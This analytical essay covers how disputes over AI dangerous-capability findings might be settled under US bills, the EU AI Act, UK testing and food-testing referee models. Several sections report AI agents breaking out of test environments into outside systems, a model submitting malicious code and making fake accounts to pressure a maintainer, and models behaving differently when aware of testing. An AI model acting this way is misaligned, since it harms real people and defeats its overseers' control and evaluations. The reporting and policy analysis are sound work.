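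None of these commitments covers disagreements. If an auditor thinks a model is dangerous and the company doesn't, the closest thing to an arbiter is a committee of the company's own board. If the government disagrees with both, it can still only make requests or issue orders. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

Companies hire their own financial auditors too, and this works tolerably well because those auditors apply accounting standards that someone else wrote, and a company that fires one for an unwelcome opinion attracts attention. Safety auditors have much weaker safeguards. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, objects that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist".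 This may be a little too strong, given how much testing already goes on, but it is fair about audits, since two auditors could examine the same company and have no common standard for deciding whether it had passed.

The accord could still help in a dispute like June's. An auditor that already had access to a model without its safeguards could have compared the output of Amazon's bypass with what other models produce, giving officials a third account within days, though it is unclear whether they would have trusted it. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

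### The July version of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal procedure for disputing a finding is in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Trahan has since produced a new version without Obernolte, so the July text is unlikely to become law as written. It is still a serious attempt to specify who would decide what.

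Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), private bodies would do the routine checking. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation of its choice, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften the report before officials saw it.

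The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. If the two still disagreed, the Under Secretary could require a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. This is close to a retest, although the bill does not require a different organisation to do it. Later regulations would determine when corrective action becomes compulsory.

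Under the bill, verifiers would judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A laboratory can estimate parts of that risk, but weighing it against the benefits is a policy judgement, which a private company would be the first to make.

The bill also provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks. The panels would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking the verifiers' licences, but the bill gives them no part in deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

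The Commerce Secretary would make that decision in an emergency. He could suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and he could issue a provisional order, a form of interim order, before making the full finding. The timetable would run like this:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless he decides in writing that the danger is too imminent.
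2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
3. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the application.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, unless a final order has replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it if he makes a new finding.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information he had relied on. He would also bear the burden of proving that "adequate evidence", the bill's standard, supports the order. Anthropic got neither in June. The developer could argue its case, but the Secretary, who had already decided against it, could appoint the hearing officer and would make the final determination himself. He would have to consult the Under Secretary, the government's specialist, but would not need the Under Secretary's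 agreement.

The bill requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a full finding, but only if he "has published methods bearing on the finding". A Secretary who publishes no methods therefore owes the developer no assessment. This weakness matters more now that CAISI no longer publishes regularly.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could then set the final order aside on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, he could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without any court examining his evidence. A second provisional order would require materially different facts.

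Under this timetable, if Anthropic had applied for a hearing on the first evening of the June dispute, the Secretary would have had until July 12 to decide, more than a week after the model actually came back. Applying for the order's withdrawal would have been quicker, because the Secretary must grant or refuse such a request within 14 days. Negotiation would probably still have been faster than the hearing, but Anthropic would have negotiated with the government's evidence or the expectation of receiving it soon.

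The bill would also have given the two sides a common definition of catastrophic risk. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of several ways, such as by giving help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have cited its comparison with other AI models to argue that such help was already public. But the bill excludes information available elsewhere only if the source is "other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. The government could have replied that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 therefore didn't count. It isn't clear from the text which side would have been right, but the definition would have narrowed an argument in which the two sides were using different baselines.

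The July text would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. If read broadly, the clause might even cover a request like the one to OpenAI. But it would apply only to restrictions based at least substantially on that risk. A future Secretary could avoid it by instead citing diversion to foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick cited in his letter to Anthropic.

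### Three newer proposals

Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system, and let the government block dangerous models.

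| Proposal | Who tests | How the government can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Barred on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Developer needs approval before release | Survive |
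| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Survive |

The MONITOR Act changes who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under an emergency-order system, a model stays on the market until the government acts, so the developer benefits from any doubt. A licensing system keeps the model off the market until the government approves it, so the developer would have to wait if testers could not rule a capability out. The government would have no need to rush out an order against a model it hasn't approved, but the developer would badly need a deadline for the decision.

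The SAFE draft would do most to solve the problem of access. Evaluators who work inside a company can test a model before anyone uses it, even the company's own staff, and can see how the developer ran its tests, so it would be much harder to accuse them of relying on a secondhand report. But the government would both run the tests and make the decision. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would at least separate the two jobs by using private verifiers, though these verifiers would have their own conflict of interest if they depended on developers for business.

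Emergency powers under the SAFE draft would be available almost as soon as it became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three proposals, but they call this delay its biggest problem because AI moves so quickly. The delay also means that, for up to 18 months, the Secretary could halt a model before most of the testing system that should inform such a decision existed.

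The comparison by Hashim and colleagues covers testing and blocking, but includes little on a developer's right to notice, a hearing, expert advice or an appeal. The SAFE draft's sponsors have promised both "strong government oversight and due process". In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they describe the emergency power as "targeted" and reserve it for serious and immediate danger, but do not explain how a company could contest its use. The hearing, the 45-day limit and the burden of proof in the July FRONTIER text may not carry over to the newer proposals, including the one with the same name.

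None of this is law. The present Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

### What the states require

Three states have frontier AI laws, which mostly cover what companies must document and report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the first two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

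Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state.

None of these duties requires a state official to decide what a model can do, so they provide no way to settle a disputed technical finding. A disagreement would most likely reach a court as a claim that a company had broken its own framework or made a false report. The judge might then have to decide whether the company's testing was honest or adequate. Illinois's audits will provide new evidence for such cases, but an auditor's opinion that a developer has followed its procedures does not establish that its model is safe.

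### Discretion or a statute

The best argument for leaving these decisions to the executive is that the danger may be urgent, as officials believed it was in June. Some of the evidence may come from intelligence sources, and some, such as a working jailbreak, would be dangerous to publish. Officials can also respond better to surprises if they have discretion. The July FRONTIER text applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it lets officials raise that figure but not lower it. If a developer built an equally dangerous model with less computation than that, the Secretary could not use the bill's emergency power against it.

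Supporters of a statute argue that the same discretion lets officials act for bad reasons and hide them. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. In one, officials give one political party early access to a new model before an election and keep it from the other. In the second, they hold back a model to help a rival company in which the president's family has invested. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it took Fable 5 offline, and it has published neither its framework nor its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision is honest or vindictive. The center still accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants that power to come with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

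The July text largely answers the argument that the Secretary needs discretion to act quickly. In a real emergency, he could act without notice, and the order would bind the developer on receipt. He would have to give reasons and hear the developer's side, but mostly afterwards. It is hard to see how public safety would benefit if he never had to explain such an order.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. The July text lets the Secretary redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex, but its hearing clause requires him to give the developer all the information he relied on, with no exception for classified material. If his best evidence came from a foreign intelligence source, he would have to reveal it to the developer or make his case without it. A Secretary who expected that choice might prefer to call the developer and ask for a voluntary delay.

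## Who has the last word in Europe and across borders

The European Union has a written procedure for the kind of dispute that the United States handled in June by phone call and letter. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers how officials can test a general-purpose AI model, what they can then require of its developer, and how the developer can respond. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the procedure through its AI Office and has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The Commission both investigates and decides. Outside experts can warn it or run tests for it, but nobody independent of the Commission rules on what a model can do until a case reaches the EU's courts, which can review the Commission's decisions.

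### Contesting the label

The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks these models pose. According to *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once it meets a threshold for high-impact capabilities, and the amount of computing used in training can trigger that presumption. Developers know how much computing they have used, so it is usually easy to establish whether that amount triggers the presumption.

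A developer can still argue that its model is an exception. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks. The Commission judges those arguments, and the label stays unless the developer has demonstrated that the model poses no such risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it is hard to show that a danger is absent.

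The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A developer whose only objection is that the Commission misread the original evidence has no new reasons to give, so it would have to go to court. The delay is easier to accept because designation does not take a model off the market.

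### The scientific panel

The Act's scientific panel appears at first to be the adjudicator that was missing in June. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, requires the Commission to choose members through an open call. Members can't work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public.

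The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, it can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. At least a simple majority of the panel must vote for the alert, or 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. This is a high threshold for acting on a suspicion, but an alert could harm a developer whose model turns out to be safe.

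The panel can't obtain evidence from a developer on its own. The member leading a task can ask for information if a third of the panel supports the request, but the AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office also has two weeks to process a complete alert and can close it without taking any measures, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission could lawfully ignore 31 experts it had chosen, though it might find this awkward, especially if their alert became public.

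### Testing the model

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of the member states. The Office can do this to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the documents the developer has supplied aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The European Commission can demand more access than most outside testers have had. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, allows access to source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it. Testers may ask to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model, and their access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede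 the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do. This prevents the developer from learning the test questions, but it also leaves the developer without its own record of a disputed run.

The developer has little influence over who does the testing. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, earlier appointments, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably sensible, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked with the companies that make them. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

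The experts test on the Commission's behalf, but the regulation does not make their conclusions binding or give the developer a right to a second test by another laboratory. If the experts and the developer disagree about whether the elicitation was adequate or how large the capability gain is, the Commission weighs the arguments itself.

### From a test result to a withdrawal

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it may ask for risk reduction when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article therefore requires less evidence for a recall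 than for risk reduction. A court might well require more evidence for a recall, since it would be odd to need an evaluation before asking for a new filter but not before asking for a recall.

The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. Anthropic's June settlement with the Commerce Department was a similar bargain, but in the EU the commitments would at least be part of a formal decision.

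The Act also gives developers some procedural rights from an older EU regulation on product safety checks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* sets out. Under *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company what remedies it has. They must also give it at least 10 working days to be heard beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent. If the same rule had applied to the Fable 5 order, Anthropic could have had two weeks to be heard instead of an afternoon, though the officials would surely have invoked the exception for urgency.

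The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning one that looks sound before a full investigation, but a danger that involved no infringement would not be enough. The implementing regulation sets no maximum length for such an order, whereas a provisional order under the July FRONTIER text would lapse after 45 days.

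A developer gets the most protection when the European Commission wants to fine it. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules, supplying misleading information, refusing access or failing to carry out a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.

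The company can also see the file at that stage. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. The Commission normally shows the unredacted documents only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has engaged and named in advance. This gives the company a real chance to check the Commission's technical case. But it has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, and the regulation has no rule on whether raw logs from an evaluation count as internal. Those logs could be the most important evidence in a dispute over elicitation.

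The EU's courts have the last word. *Recital 169*, also on Mishcon de Reya's site, confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. That jurisdiction applies to penalties, so a developer contesting a recall would have to rely on the court's ordinary powers of review. The court could therefore review a fine more fully than the finding behind a recall.

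Giving one body all these jobs has advantages. *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, says developers of general-purpose models can expect more certainty about fines because only the Commission can impose them, while penalties for other AI systems depend on each member state. A single specialist office can also act faster than a tribunal that has to learn the subject. The drawback, which the July FRONTIER text shares, is that the people who built the case against a developer belong to the institution that judges its reply.

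### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has not yet used this procedure to reach a decision on a developer's model. The procedure's first test came in the summer, after AI agents got out of their test environments in two sets of incidents. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies.

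Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests had gone to the developers of the world's most advanced models. These requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

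By December 6 the inquiries had gone no further than these requests, which were made under *Article 91* (European Commission). A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or possibly January.

The companies disclosed the break-ins themselves, so the main dispute is whether the AI Act applies. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act exempts models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts test incidents outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment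 during internal research.

The lawyers' argument is strong for a model that was not yet on the market. It is weaker for one that was already on the market when the test went wrong, because the exemption covers what happens before a model is put on the market. The Act also imposes at least one duty during development. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It is therefore hard to argue that the Act doesn't apply to unreleased models at all, but a duty to notify the Commission is much narrower than a duty to keep a test secure.

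The answer matters beyond these two cases because developers and governments most need to settle a dangerous-capability finding before release, when holding a model back is easiest. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the Commission may have its strongest powers only after the public has the model. The Commission will be the first to decide whether the exemption applies, and a company that disagrees can take the question to the Court of Justice.

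### A British laboratory without legal powers

UK AISI has much of the expertise an adjudicator would need but none of the authority. It tests models by agreement with their developers and can't block a release, whatever it finds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It found that almost every evaluation body in the sample also lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposed a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer.

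*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability in which an overseer must be able to observe what the overseen party does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. UK AISI can do the first when a developer cooperates. The Commission can do all three, so a mistake by the Commission would harm a developer far more.

UK AISI's influence therefore depends largely on what it reports and whether people trust it. A test in July 2026 strained that trust somewhat when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Schwab and colleagues note that UK AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs.

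In October both organisations published their own analyses. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, UK AISI found that no harm had resulted and replayed the scenario to learn why the model had behaved that way. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and reported that the test had run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

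According to both analyses, the model itself was at fault. UK AISI's analysis helps more to explain the cause, since its replays are evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated. Anthropic had given a somewhat different account of separate incidents of its own in September. Testers had told the models in those incidents that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those cases. The replays don't contradict that account, since they concern a different test, but they make it less safe to assume that a model will stop if it is told the target is real.

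Neither organisation was neutral, because UK AISI had run a test that reached a real project and Anthropic had built the model that attacked it. Publishing in parallel still worked fairly well, since each could check the other's account against its own knowledge of the incident. It left open at least the question of how much newer Claude models had improved. They attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect their awareness of the test. If the two reports had contradicted each other, nobody would have had the job of deciding between them.

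### Who gets to test first

A tester that relies on agreement can also be made to wait behind another government's testers. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and justified it by saying that the companies were American.

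If that was already the policy in June, it left room for British testing before a release, since UK AISI had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. It is reasonable for the US government to want to test first, particularly if a model might expose weaknesses in government networks. But Britain can then offer a second opinion only after US officials have formed theirs, and perhaps acted on it. A developer that disputed an American finding would have trouble getting help from the most experienced foreign laboratory while the decision was still open.

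The Fable 5 order would have made this worse, because on its face the licence requirement for foreign nationals also covered foreign government testers. The same obstacle could be more serious for the EU, because the Commission can demand access to a model's parameters and fine a company that refuses. If the Commerce Department had prohibited that access, the developer would have to break one order to obey the other. This conflict did not arise in June, when the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun.

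A European finding might also change little outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe a debate in which one side expects developers to sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which is cheap. The other side points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so keeping a separate version for each market would be expensive. On that view, a European demand for extra filters could affect only users in Europe, while a demand to retrain the model would probably affect users everywhere. Schwab and colleagues also cite the sceptic Anton Leicht, who thinks that enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile and that international agreements can't bind a US government intent on controlling its own AI industry.

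### American findings about Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models raise the opposite problem, because the companies have no formal way to contest the government's published findings. DeepSeek can publish a reply to CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind the leading American systems, but CAISI has no appeal procedure. A published evaluation does not itself restrict a model, though it can influence customers and officials.

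CAISI is arguably not a disinterested judge, because it belongs to the department that controls technology exports to China and it used private tests that DeepSeek could not inspect. A developer that thinks those tests favour American models can't show it without seeing them. CAISI committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, which partly answers this criticism, but it chose the list itself.

Outsiders can check American findings about Chinese models more easily than those about American models, including Fable 5. DeepSeek's parameters are public, so another laboratory can repeat the published tests without permission from the company or either government. Readers can already compare CAISI's figure with UK AISI's separate estimate for cyber tasks. An independent check of a closed American model depends on the developer's consent and, since September at the latest, on the US government's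 timetable too.

### A draft treaty with a dispute clause

No international body can rule on what an AI model is able to do, and the procedure governments use for trade disputes was built for other purposes. One detailed proposal for a new arrangement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce that halt. The treaty's dispute article sets deadlines in hours and days, while the EU procedure allows weeks and months.

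Such short deadlines are more plausible than they sound because the treaty's rules mostly don't depend on what a model can do. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors could check a building for undeclared chips within days, but they could not complete an eight-week biology trial in that time.

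However, the amount of computing used in training is a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and that better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more capable over time, so they suggest low thresholds. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum. Their treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. This would revive disputes over facts, since two competent scientists could easily disagree about where a new training method leads.

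Under the draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so neither could outvote the other. Each would also keep its own means of verifying compliance, because Scher and colleagues assume neither would trust the other's word. If the two disagreed about what an inspection had found, the technical body could advise them, but they would have to settle the dispute themselves.

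## Retesting by a referee laboratory and scoring severity on an agreed scale

When a food company and a government inspector get different results from the same shipment, a third laboratory can repeat the test. Britain has had such a referee laboratory since 1875. In a capability dispute, a retest mainly shows whether a result reproduces, which is the narrowest question. Food regulators have also had to decide how far two honestly obtained results may differ and who loses when a result is close to the legal limit, and anyone who referees AI tests will have to decide the same things.

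### The Government Chemist

The British referee is the Government Chemist, a scientist at the company LGC. The state privatised LGC in 1996 but kept the public role through an agreement with the trade secretary, according to *Government Chemist Programme Referee Cases Update* (Walker, 2016). The government still funds the work, and a group drawn from regulators, industry, trade and consumer associations, and universities oversees it.

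Most disputes are between a food business and a local or port health authority, as Food Safety News' *GMOs and mycotoxins on Government Chemist’s radar* (2023) reports. Food Safety News' *Government Chemist sees cases reduce because of pandemic* (2021) explains that an inspector normally takes a formal sample in three parts. The authority's analyst tests one part, and the business may have another tested. If the results conflict, the remaining part goes to the Government Chemist. The inspector therefore sets aside the referee's part before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute.

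A referee test is more thorough than a routine one. Hancock (2021), in *Review of Referee Cases*, lists the typical steps. Staff check that a dispute really exists, look up the law, and try out a method. They then run three sets of three tests, use more than one technique, and have a witness present. In a review of 2024, the Government Chemist (2025) adds that statisticians examine the data independently, and that no result goes out until the Government Chemist or a deputy has approved the file. The review describes six cases:

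| Product | What the parties disputed | Referee's finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen okra | Acephate, a pesticide (limit 0.01 mg/kg) | 0.021 mg/kg | Failed |
| Melamine bowls | Formaldehyde leaching into food | Under the 15 mg/kg limit, but rose between the first and second tests | Failed |
| Basmati rice | Aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin (limit 2.0 μg/kg) | 2.30 μg/kg | Rejected at the border |
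| Basmati rice | Propiconazole, a pesticide (limit 0.01 mg/kg) | Below 0.004 mg/kg | Reported as not detected |
| Passion fruit | Bifenazate, a pesticide | No test needed | Official laboratory found its own calculation error |
| Jelly pieces for bubble tea | A banned-additive question and the risk of choking | None yet | Still open |

The business lost three of the five finished cases and won two. Five cases are too few to prove much, but a referee that sometimes clears the product is more believable than one that never does. In the okra case, allowing for measurement uncertainty, the true level was between 0.013 and 0.030 mg/kg, so even the lowest plausible figure was over the limit.

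Only the jelly case involved a question of danger as well as content. A laboratory can test for konjac, the additive in question, by chemical analysis, but deciding whether a sweet is likely to choke someone is partly a judgement about who eats it and how. That probably helps explain why this case was still open when the review went to print.

The Government Chemist handles few cases. It received seven in the year to June 2021, which Food Safety News reports was well below normal because of the pandemic. The caseload may be low because the threat of a retest keeps both sides honest, or because businesses don't know they can ask for one. The Government Chemist attributes part of the increase in 2024 to its efforts to tell them. Either way, a country has to maintain a first-class laboratory for a handful of disputes a year. LGC can do this because the laboratory is also the national centre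 for chemical and biological measurement. An AI referee would need other work too, or its staff would soon lose their skill at testing new models.

### A retest, step by step

Disputes between countries have a more explicit procedure. It comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food-standards body whose texts also serve as benchmarks in trade law. Cuba adopted its 2009 guidelines unchanged as a national standard, Oficina Nacional de Normalización's *Directrices para la solución de controversias sobre los resultados (de ensayos) analíticos* (2012). The guidelines apply when an importing country says a shipment fails a test and the exporting country says it passes:

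1. **Split the sample.** On import, officials take a representative sample and divide it into three essentially identical parts. One is for the original test, and the others go into reserve.
2. **Compare the paperwork.** The two countries exchange raw data, calculations, quality-control records and details of their methods. Each then reconsiders its own conclusion. Many errors, like the one in the passion fruit case, should come to light here without another test.
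3. **Test a reserve part.** The importer's laboratory does this with an expert from the exporting country watching, or a laboratory chosen by the exporter does it.
4. **Compare the two results.** If they differ by less than a critical difference, the importer's original conclusion stands.
5. **Go to a third laboratory.** If the dispute persists, a laboratory that both countries accept tests what is left. If they can't agree on one, the importer may choose. The earlier results no longer count, and the final decision rests on the third laboratory's result alone.

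The critical difference combines the uncertainties of both results, U₁ and U₂:

Δ = √(U₁² + U₂²)

Suppose the limit is 10 units, the importer measures 12 ± 3, and the reserve sample gives 9 ± 3. The results differ by 3, which is less than the critical difference of √18, or about 4.2. The importer's conclusion therefore stands and the shipment fails, even though the newer result is under the limit. In a close case, this seemingly neutral formula puts the burden of proof on the exporter.

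Both countries must agree to use the procedure, and their laboratories must meet quality standards, use validated methods and report their uncertainty. It covers only disagreements about analysis, not about whether the sample represented the shipment.

In the European Union, Article 35 of Regulation 2017/625 gives a food business the right to a "second expert opinion" at its own expense. The version that Britain kept, *Second expert opinion*, gives the business a basic right to have another qualified expert review the documents. Inspectors must also take enough material for a further test if the business asks and it is feasible. A request does not stop the authorities from acting on a danger at once.

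The Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Guidance for Food Business Operators Supervised by the Health Service Executive* (2024) sets out a detailed procedure. If the document review doesn't settle the matter, a second official laboratory acts as referee. The laboratory whose result is disputed chooses the referee, and the business has no say in the choice. The business can watch staff prepare the sample, and it pays for the referee's work. The referee's decision ends the dispute with the health service, but the guidance describes it as an expert opinion, not a legal ruling, so a court could still hear the matter.

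The published time limits together allow up to 59 working days before the referee laboratory starts work. That is tolerable for frozen okra already in a warehouse under official control, but the Fable 5 dispute took only eighteen days from order to withdrawal.

### How far apart two honest results can be

Laboratories that test identical material rarely get identical numbers. To learn how much disagreement is normal, chemists send the same samples to many laboratories and calculate the standard deviation of the results, σ. The gap between two laboratories' results varies more than either result does, by a factor of √2, and about 95% of such gaps are within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The reproducibility limit, R, is therefore

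R = 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ.

ISO 5725, the general international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, rounds the factor to 2.8. Two competent laboratories will differ by more than R only about one time in twenty, so a larger gap suggests that one of them did something different.

ISO's *Petroleum and related products* (2025), a draft standard for the oil trade, works through an example. A seller certifies a batch of petrol at 95.1 octane, just above the required 95.0. The buyer measures 94.7 and complains. The 0.4 gap is within the test's reproducibility limit, R, of 0.7, so both results are valid, although only the seller's meets the requirement. Each laboratory then discards its result and runs three new tests. The new averages are 95.07 and 94.90. Their mean is 94.985, which rounds to 95.0, so the petrol passes.

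Both sides had agreed to let a rounding rule decide what happened to a tanker of petrol, silly as that may seem, before they knew whom the rule would help. In June, the US government and Anthropic had no rule that they had both accepted in advance.

If the new tests had not settled the matter, the parties would have brought in at least one more laboratory that was "neutral, expert and accepted by the two parties". Unlike Codex, the oil standard still counts the original laboratories' retests. If all three results are reasonably close, their average settles the dispute. If one is far from the others, it is discarded and the other two are used.

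The draft also has an optional procedure that expresses the burden of proof as a number. Buyer and seller agree in advance on the "criticality" of a specification, which is the highest probability the buyer will tolerate of accepting a batch whose true quality is exactly at the limit. At 5%, the seller has to beat the limit by a clear margin, while at 95% the buyer can reject a batch only if it misses by a clear margin. Regulators could write a figure like this into an AI threshold, which would be much better than arguing after the results are in about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

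### An invented example with an AI model

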